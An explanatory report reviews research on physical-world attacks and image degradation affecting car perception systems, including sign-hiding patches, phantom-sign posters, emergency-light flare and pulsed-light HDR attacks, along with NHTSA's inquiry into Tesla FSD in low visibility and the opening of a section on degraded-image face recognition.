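The experiment supported less than the paper's title claimed. At 1.5 metres the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. In another set of prints, one alteration reduced detection more at the longer distance, from 30 to 7 per cent. Lu and colleagues left open whether a pattern could work from most distances, and other researchers soon extended the range by designing each pattern at many sizes at once.

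The objection is weaker for a degraded camera. A printed pattern loses its fine detail as the car moves away, but a blur caused by sound or a smear on the lens affects the frames at every distance. The effect still depends on distance, because an 8-pixel smear ruins a sign 15 pixels wide but does much less to one 100 pixels wide. A car with a blurred camera may therefore detect a sign only near the end of its approach, perhaps too late to stop.

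### Printed patches on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They informed the manufacturers of the results and did not reveal which car was which.

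The researchers rebuilt three attacks that use a printed patch to hide a sign from recognition systems, and designed one patch per attack for each of two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and on passing a speed limit sign.

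| Car and sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against detectors other than those the patches were designed against. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the papers mostly counted frames and the new study counted whole approaches to a sign. Even so, the original rates were poor predictors of the results on the cars. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed in all ten of its combinations. The attack with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, hid the stop sign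 from Car 2 in all three runs when the patch was designed against one of the two detectors, and in none when it was designed against the other.

The risk is also more uneven than the average suggests. Two of the six patches worked every time on Car 2's stop-sign function, but neither affected its reading of speed limits. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every sale by five brands, although the team tested just one model each from four of them.

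The tests used sharp printed patches and did not blur or dazzle the cars' cameras. Much of the failure probably came from the patches, because a pattern tuned to one detector often doesn't work on another. Ordinary blur doesn't need to be tuned to a detector, and in the software simulations it lowered the scores of every detector tested. The 6.67 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often a degradation attack would hide a sign from these cars. However, the way the cars handle a sign after detecting it would affect both kinds of attack.

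### A car that remembers the sign

While looking for reasons for the low success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues found a design they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still displayed the sign correctly every time, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary tracking software usually discards an object within about three seconds.

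A single good look is therefore enough for such a car to know about a sign, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every chance the car has to detect it. An attacker who wants to create a sign that is not there needs to succeed only once. If the car has n separate chances, and the attack works on each with probability p, then

hiding succeeds overall with probability pⁿ

creating succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

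Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign must work every time, so if it works 90 per cent of the time at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so if it works 10 per cent of the time at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

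Wang, Xie and colleagues built their own measures on the same reasoning. They divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to store a sign, and multiply the hiding rates for all the stretches together. The number of stretches is

m = d / (v · t)

where d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store the sign. With five stretches and a 50 per cent rate on each, hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and creating 97 per cent.

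They then re-scored the three published attacks with rates they measured outdoors, on the detectors the attacks were designed for. Over a whole approach, the average hiding rates fell from 56.8, 87.1 and 47.5 per cent to 6.6, 45.1 and 5.2 per cent. Against six other detectors, the overall average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent. One attack has both a hiding and a creating version. The hiding version looked about three times as effective when they averaged over frames, but over a whole approach the estimates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for creating.

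These estimates depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign. The experiments showed that one second is enough, but a shorter time might be too. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If it needs a full second to store a sign, it has about two chances, and an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 79 per cent of approaches. If it needs a twentieth of a second, it has about 45 chances, and the same attack succeeds in about 1 per cent. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over this whole range.

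The slow test speed also helped the cars. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour, so it has roughly six times as many chances to detect objects correctly despite the patch.

Memory does not fully explain the failures. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car that the patches fooled did have one. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, which seems fair. It explains why an attack that often succeeds on single frames may still fail to hide a sign from a car, but poor transfer from one detector to another may have caused most of the 28 failures.

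The formulas treat each chance as independent, but a lasting blur tends to spoil all ten together, which weakens the protection from memory. In the extreme case, where one outcome decides all ten, an attack with a 90 per cent success rate hides the sign in 90 per cent of approaches. Outcomes are also linked for patches, though less strongly, because patches work better at some distances than others. In this example, real blur would probably hide the sign in between 35 and 90 per cent of approaches, and closer to 90 if the blur is steady.

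The effect of memory on altering attacks depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones, which nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know. If later readings replace earlier ones, the car acts on its last reading before passing the sign, which would suit the flickering-lamp attack that worked best within 25 metres. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to cause a misreading from far away.

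### Phantom signs on production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look to people like logos or street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. They placed the posters ahead of or beside two production cars from leading brands and drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away from the site between runs to clear its memory. One car displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour and the other a warning of children crossing. The overall success rate was 97 per cent.

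That result is very different from 6.67 per cent, and it fits the prediction that creating a sign is easier than hiding one. However, the posters were also better designed, which confounds the comparison. On ordinary detectors they worked in 83.3 per cent of frames on average, far more often than earlier posters. An experimenter in the back seat judged success by watching the display, so the test does not show whether either car would have braked.

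Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with the new poster and in none with the earlier ones. At least one of the earlier designs became readable only within about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. One detection may be enough to put a sign on a dashboard, but it has to come early to change how the car drives.

The Poltergeist simulations showed that camera blur rarely produces a convincing stop sign. Even a rare phantom sign could matter, because a car with memory would retain it after the blur cleared, but neither of these experiments on production cars tested this.

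### From missed frames to missed stops

In the earlier simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, patches hid a stop sign in up to 71.2 per cent of frames but never made the car run it. The researchers also tested whether a different patch design would change that result. The original designers had optimised the patches evenly over all the sizes at which a sign might appear. Wang, Luo and colleagues concentrated on the distances that determine whether the car can still stop, and matched the sizes to what a camera records on a real approach. They reported results for speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an untouched sign, with ten runs at each speed.

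| Detector in the car | Speed (miles an hour) | Violations with original patch | Violations with redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

The average is about 72 per cent. With YOLO v5, the redesign raised the average share of missed frames only from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, but violations at 35 miles an hour rose from none to ten out of ten because of where the extra misses fell. Reaching 10 per cent at the lowest speed required a further change to the patch, because a slow car can start braking very close to the sign, where the patches worked worst.

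The zero violation rates for the original patches depend on the settings of the simulated car. In a separate test at 35 miles an hour, Wang, Luo and colleagues varied how quickly the tracker forgets a missed object and how hard the car brakes. The original patch caused no violations under hard braking, but under gentle braking it caused them in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker and 50 per cent with another. From that speed, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard and about 36 if it brakes gently, so the gently braking car has to start braking at a distance where the patch hides the sign almost completely.

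The result also differs for other objects. A printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs on average before redesign, and in 82 per cent afterwards. The comparison does not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused some of those collisions.

These simulated cars did not remember signs for as long as Cars 2, 3 and 4 did. The simulated trackers dropped a sign after 5 to 40 consecutive missed frames, which makes hiding a sign easier than on a car that stores the sign until the car has passed.

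*AD²* repeated this kind of test with blur on two driving programs that turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. The experimenters imitated the Poltergeist attack by blurring the images from all the cameras and left the other sensors, including lidar, untouched. The table shows each program's driving score out of 100.

| Blur applied to | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| No frames | 100 | 74.2 |
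| One frame in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One frame in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Both cars left their lane under constant blur and eventually got stuck against an obstacle, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller drops are less certain, because the experiment used a single route of 1,130 metres and other results from it are erratic. For example, with simulated electromagnetic interference in one frame in four, Transfuser scored 13 at the mildest strength and a perfect 100 at the strongest. Interfuser's higher scores under occasional blur are probably partly due to a built-in safety controller, which also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on the clear route.

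The study also tested a defense, a small network that compares overlapping cameras and successive frames. It identified every attacked image in the test set, and every simpler method the researchers tried also identified all the blurred images. A car that detects that its view is degraded can slow down or stop, which makes heavy blur less useful to an attacker. The test set contained only simulated images, either clean or subjected to one of three kinds of attack, so the results do not show how often rain or a dirty lens would cause false alarms.

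### Emergency lights and driver-assistance cameras

Flashing lights on police cars and fire engines can unintentionally degrade a camera's picture. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *PaniCar* after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They also considered an attacker who sets up such lights on purpose.

They recorded video with seven commercial driver-assistance products. Two were built into cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and five were inexpensive add-on devices from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran the video through four widely available detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

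In the Tesla footage, a white car carried red and blue lights on its roof. The detectors' confidence scores for the car were steady and above 0.9 while the lights were off, but fluctuated once they were on, falling below 0.4 at their lowest. SSD scored the car 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. Scores fluctuated similarly in footage from the other devices, though the size of the swings varied by camera.

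The most likely cause is lens flare, which spreads coloured light over the car and changes its appearance. A light sensor in the laboratory confirmed that the scores rose and fell in time with the lights. The effect depended heavily on the type of light. With one blue set, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames. With a red and blue set, about 20 per cent of the scores were below 0.4.

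Darkness made the effect much stronger. Feldman and colleagues parked a grey car five metres from a phone and filmed it ten times as daylight faded, with and without flashing lights. Confidence stayed high in bright daylight or with the lights off. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still have found the car in that test.

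Feldman and colleagues added three trackers to Faster R-CNN, and its output still fell with the flashes just as before, although tracking software should fill such short gaps when the score recovers between flashes. This matters more for vehicles than for signs, because a car can safely remember where a stop sign stands but can't assume that another vehicle has stayed where it last saw it.

Feldman and colleagues used the seven commercial products only as cameras and did not measure how the products' own software responded. They state that they had no access to Tesla's detector and that their findings may differ from the real causes of the crashes. They also could not explain why radar, on the cars that had it, did not detect the parked vehicles. Their evidence shows that flashing lights can disrupt common detectors running on footage from real driver-assistance systems, but it doesn't show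 that any of those systems failed to brake.

The researchers reported the results to the manufacturers and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA replied that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This is independent evidence of the general problem, although NHTSA gave no cause. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that adversarial changes to the environment were not covered by its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws.

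### Removing the flare

Feldman and colleagues tested four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. All four lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence, from 0.63 on the untreated video to between 0.44 and 0.59, though the treated pictures may have looked better to people. Three of the methods also took at least 40 milliseconds per frame, too slow for a car that processes 30 frames a second.

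Their own defence, Caracetamol, has two branches. In one, a network trained to remove the lights' flare cleans each frame and passes it to a copy of the car's detector retrained on night-time driving pictures with artificial emergency lights added. In the other, the original detector runs on the untouched frame. The system combines both sets of detections, so cleaning cannot make it miss anything the original detector finds.

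| Detector | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Lowest confidence before | Lowest confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The rise in the lowest score matters most, because the detector loses a vehicle when its score is lowest. This rise was large for YOLOv3 and negligible for SSD. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, so the cleaning network added almost nothing. YOLOv3 needed both steps, since it averaged 0.54 with retraining alone and 0.48 with cleaning alone.

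The evaluation measured confidence in vehicles that were present but did not count false alarms, which could rise if retraining made the detector more likely to report a car. The running times also appear to cover the cleaning network and the retrained detector but not the original detector running alongside them. The YOLOv3 version took 26 milliseconds a frame on one graphics card, and a car that also ran the original detector on the same chip would need longer.

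Feldman and colleagues consider the defence safe from adversaries because nobody can add finely designed digital noise to an emergency light. But an attacker could still choose the colour, pattern and position of the lights, and the researchers' own tests found large differences between two ordinary sets of lights.

### A pulsed light aimed at a driver-assistance device

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) came a step closer to testing a whole product. Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which merges several pictures taken in quick succession at different exposure times so that both bright and dark areas keep their detail. The merging assumes that the light stays the same throughout. A pulsed lamp aimed at the lens can fall on some exposures and miss others, and merging them may leave the finished picture darker than it would be without the lamp.

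The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a device that drivers fit to their own cars to run OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The experimenters kept the device stationary outdoors and filmed scenes that included a traffic cone. Under the pulsed light, the area around the cone was severely dark in 23.0 per cent of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 per cent. OpenPilot's screen normally shows a planned path in green, or in red if something blocks it, but it showed neither during the attack.

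Here image degradation directly changed what a working driver-assistance product displays, a result that neither the patch tests nor PaniCar provides. Domeke and colleagues do not say which part of the software was responsible. Because the device was stationary, the test also can't show whether a moving car would have braked, carried on or handed control to the driver. A missing path might be the safest of the possible failures if it prompts the driver to take over.

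Their simulations suggest that the attack works best at short range, in dim surroundings and with the lamp pointed almost straight at the lens. A passing car would meet these conditions only briefly. The attack does not require access to the camera or exact timing. Its effect varied by product. An iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark frames half the time, while other cameras mainly produced frames that were too bright.

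The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards any that disagree too much with the rest. In a night-time reconstruction test, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, rejected no clean ones, and cut the typical error in brightness from 60.5 to 12.6 per cent. Domeke and colleagues ran that test on their own merging software because the processing in commercial cameras is proprietary.

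## Crash investigations in poor visibility

The main evidence that degraded images can contribute to crashes on public roads comes from the US regulator NHTSA, which began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras and software. NHTSA notes that Tesla classes it as partial automation, which needs a fully attentive driver. The agency attributes the poor visibility in these crashes to sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and does not mention an attacker.

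### Nine crashes

The inquiry started with four crashes. In the worst, a 2021 Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian in November 2023. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one allegedly caused an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the inquiry covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means NHTSA has found enough to suggest a safety problem may exist. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

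The inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 at the first stage. The current estimate includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD activated, so it counts cars that might have the problem, whether or not they have shown it. The agency learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla, seven from media reports or the crash reports that carmakers must file, and none from owners' complaints.

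### The warning that came too late

NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation with the summary *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The alleged defect is the failure of FSD's degradation detection system to recognise poor camera vision and warn the driver, rather than the poor vision in fog itself. Tesla developed this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

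Tesla has not published how the system works. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, investigators ask for the size of the training datasets, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in them, and the confidence value that triggers an alert. These questions suggest that a trained classifier scores the camera's view for degradation and reacts when the score passes a threshold. The car must then either keep driving or hand over control, and the driver has to notice the alert and respond. NHTSA also asks how long the car takes to complete each of its steps.

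If a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 21 metres before braking starts and about 14 more under hard braking. An alert therefore has to come at least 2.5 seconds before impact. At 110 kilometres an hour, it has to come about 3.7 seconds before.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software that detects vehicles and the software that judges visibility use the same cameras, so one washed-out image can cause both to fail. NHTSA suspects that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

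Lowering the threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more false ones. Drivers learn to ignore an alert that sounds whenever the sun is low, and a car that slows for harmless haze can be hit from behind. The agency asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up to do so.

On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed a separate inquiry, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the closure to a low demonstrated hazard. This finding may make it easier to argue for a more sensitive system despite the risk of needless braking, although an inquiry into braking in general provides little evidence of how drivers would respond to frequent warnings in fog.

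### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla began work on an improved degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after filing its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it still did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had been running it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented three crashes. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has said publicly why the update would not have affected the other six. The updated system may still not recognise some kinds of glare or dust, or it may recognise them too late for a driver to act. NHTSA's concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", which fits either explanation.

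On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests software that works from the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that processing discards, but not detail in parts of the sensor that glare has saturated. Fog and dust pose a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests and for a judgement on whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash.

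### "Radar Saves Us"

The July letter contains 24 requests. The one that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the related emails, test records and safety assessments.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but an engineer could give the same title to a proposal that colleagues then tested and rejected, so the test records would matter more than the title.

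In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has also requested the studies behind that decision. Better recognition of poor visibility may not help much if the system shows the driver only a silent yellow message.

The agency also lists fifteen public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

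Tesla had until 12 August to answer and risked penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it did not. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the crash data. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material.

No public version of those answers has appeared, and Tesla's earlier practice makes one unlikely. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla sought confidentiality for its first reply. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire later reply, which left the agency with nothing to release. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the first-stage file were redacted or were requests for redaction.

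In early December 2026 the inquiry was still open, and NHTSA had not announced a recall. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), is an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site. It adds that a version of FSD released in November adjusts the car's speed for bad weather. If so, this could help even when the warning fails, because a slower car needs less distance to stop.

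### Whether a second sensor would help

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in May 2021. Electrek reports that some of its engineers objected, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as arguing that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, the amount of useful information relative to error. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them and may choose the worse one.

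A made-up example shows when this is right. Suppose a camera's distance estimates have a typical error of 1 metre in clear weather and 8 metres in fog, while a radar's error is 4 metres in both, and the two sensors' errors are unrelated. Software can combine them as

estimate = w · camera + (1 − w) · radar

where w is the weight it gives the camera. The best weight is the radar's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, which is 0.94 in clear weather and 0.2 in fog.

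| Method | Typical error, clear weather | Typical error, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Plain average of camera and radar | 2.1 m | 4.5 m |
| Weights fixed for clear weather | 0.97 m | 7.5 m |
| Weights adjusted to the conditions | 0.97 m | 3.6 m |

Plain averaging of the camera and radar readings doubles the error in clear weather, which is Musk's point. With suitable weights, the radar does no harm in clear weather and more than halves the error in fog. But a car with radar gets that benefit only if its software reliably detects that the camera has degraded. This may partly explain why working radar did not make up for blurred cameras in the fusion models that Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested.

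When sensors disagree, it is harder to settle whether an object exists than how far away it is. Conventional car radar measures height poorly, so a bridge and a stalled lorry can return similar echoes, and a car that acted on every echo would brake under bridges. High-resolution radar separates them better. Musk conceded to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla chose pure vision. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

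Jalopnik argues that the conditions that trouble FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. This is true of radar, whose waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide, but overstated for lidar, which uses light and also loses range in dense fog. Lidar supplies its own light, however, so a low sun affects it much less than it affects cameras. The AI-generated Chinese article says that most of China's major carmakers are adding lidar for safety and that its price has fallen to something on the order of a thousand yuan.

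Musk and his critics disagree partly because he is talking about safety over all driving, most of which takes place in good visibility, while they are talking about the small share in poor visibility. A camera-only car could be safer overall than one with radar and still be less safe in fog. The nine crashes can't settle this, because nobody has compared them with how cars with radar did in the same conditions.

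### Parked emergency vehicles

Crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, provide some evidence about cars with radar. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 765,000 Teslas after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla had started to remove radar only three months earlier, so most of the cars that crashed probably had it and still hit stationary vehicles. Their software may have discounted radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges.

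It is uncertain how much image degradation contributed to the crashes. Flashing lights disrupted common detectors in the flare experiment by Feldman and colleagues, but NHTSA's inquiry came to focus on drivers. Klender reported for Teslarati that the agency examined whether Autopilot undermined the driver's supervision. NHTSA had also raised the cars' perception in October 2021, when it asked Tesla why the company had issued no recall for software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency vehicles (Carrier Management, 2021).

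Tesla eventually recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to address driver misuse. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the update made visual alerts more prominent and let the car suspend Autosteer, its automatic steering, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla carried out the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. Four months later, the agency began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, after finding crashes in cars that already had the update.

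On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that flares and flashing lights at the scene affected the cameras. Any warning also relies on the driver being awake to respond.

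### How often this happens

Nobody outside Tesla can determine how often poor visibility leads to a crash involving FSD, and Tesla may not be able to either. The company told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving FSD. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

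The wider crash reports do not fill the gap. US rules require a report when a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of a crash. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 such reports from Tesla for July 2026, four of them for fatal crashes. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* repeats Electrek's later figures of 264 for September and 4,669 since 2019. In the Florida case, a Tesla hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help. The public version of Tesla's report omits the software version and the description of the crash, so readers can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was in use or what the cameras recorded.

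Calculating a crash rate would also require the miles driven on FSD in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. Interpreting the FSD rate would then require the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions, since people also rear-end vehicles they can't see in fog.

### Whether anyone has done it on purpose

No deliberate degradation attack on a car in ordinary traffic appears to have been publicly documented. Researchers used their own vehicles and equipment in the road tests with sound and flickering lamps. The closest reported behaviour is by drivers, some of whom have fooled Tesla's driver-monitoring camera with plastic doll heads, according to Digital Trends. The doll heads deceive the camera without degrading its image.

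An attack could in principle have gone unnoticed, since one using sound would leave no mark on the car and a few washed-out frames in a crash recording might be mistaken for ordinary glare. But a lamp strong enough to blind a forward camera would probably show up in the footage, and investigators have asked Tesla for video of every relevant crash. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources that stop the system from classifying objects properly, which is broad enough to cover a lamp deliberately aimed at the car.

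An attacker would struggle to recreate the conditions of these crashes for a particular car. Fog and low sun can cover the whole view for many seconds, which is difficult to reproduce from the roadside. At the same time, the attacker would need an obstacle in the car's path and a driver who does not step in. Better detection of degraded images would make such an attack even harder, though it might give vandals an easy way to make cars slow down or hand back control.

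## Controlled tests of face and person recognition on poor images

Unlike crash investigators, who have to reconstruct what a camera missed, testers of face recognition know in advance who is in each picture. Most of their tests use ordinary degradation, such as blur or a distant camera, without an attacker. The results are still relevant to attacks because the software receives the same blurred face whether or not the blur was deliberate.

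### How a face search works

To search for a face, the software uses a neural network to turn the cropped probe image into a list of numbers. ArcFace, a widely used network from 2019, produces 512 numbers for each face. It is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people.

The software then compares the probe's list with the list for every face in the gallery. A common measure is cosine distance. If each list is scaled to length 1, then

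distance = 1 − Σ pᵢ · gᵢ

where pᵢ and gᵢ are matching entries in the lists for the probe and the gallery face. A smaller distance means a closer resemblance.

Suppose each list has only three numbers, and the probe is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The gallery holds Anna at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Beth at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Anna's distance is 0.04 and Beth's is 0.52, so a system that returns everyone within 0.3 returns only Anna. If blur changes the probe to (0.36, 0.48, −0.8), the distances become 0.42 and 1.35. The system then returns nobody, which is a false negative if the picture shows Anna.

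A system without a threshold returns the nearest faces in order, however distant they are, so it would still put Anna first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and one with a threshold "identification". NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5 per cent of images the right person often came first, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

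US police usually work from a list of possible matches. The New York police system's list had 200 or more, according to an expert statement published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. A person then compares the faces by eye, which police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call "arguably the most important" step.

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that any search result is a false positive if the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. A system that always returns a list therefore produces false positives in every such search.

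### How errors grow with the gallery

When a search uses a threshold, the number of false positives depends on the size of the gallery. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, searching a gallery of N faces for someone who is not in it gives N · f false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The table uses an f of one in a million.

| Faces in the gallery | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
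|---|---|---|
| 167 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 48,000 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

NIST's one-to-one tests, which check whether two pictures show the same person, use a false match rate of one in a million by default, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08 per cent of true matches between border photographs.

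The formula treats all pairs of faces alike, but siblings and people of the same age, sex and ethnic background resemble each other more. The real number of false matches therefore depends on who is in the gallery.

A large search needs a much stricter threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST's one-to-many test compares algorithms at a setting where only three in a thousand searches for people who aren't in the database return a match. To meet that limit with ten million faces, an algorithm needs a false match rate of about one in 3.3 billion, according to the formula.

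Good algorithms are accurate on sharp portraits. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* quotes a NIST result in which the right person failed to come first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches of a gallery of 12 million people. That test covers only people in the gallery, so it does not measure errors in searches for people who are not. NIST (2020) attributed its low error rates to the pictures, which were mostly excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present.

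### Five kinds of damage to an artificial face

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), at the University of Pennsylvania, measured how facial recognition performs as the probe image gets worse in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They generated 50,000 artificial faces with the image generator StyleGAN3 and used other software to label each by gender and race. They then removed children and pictures that failed in processing, which left 44,438 faces.

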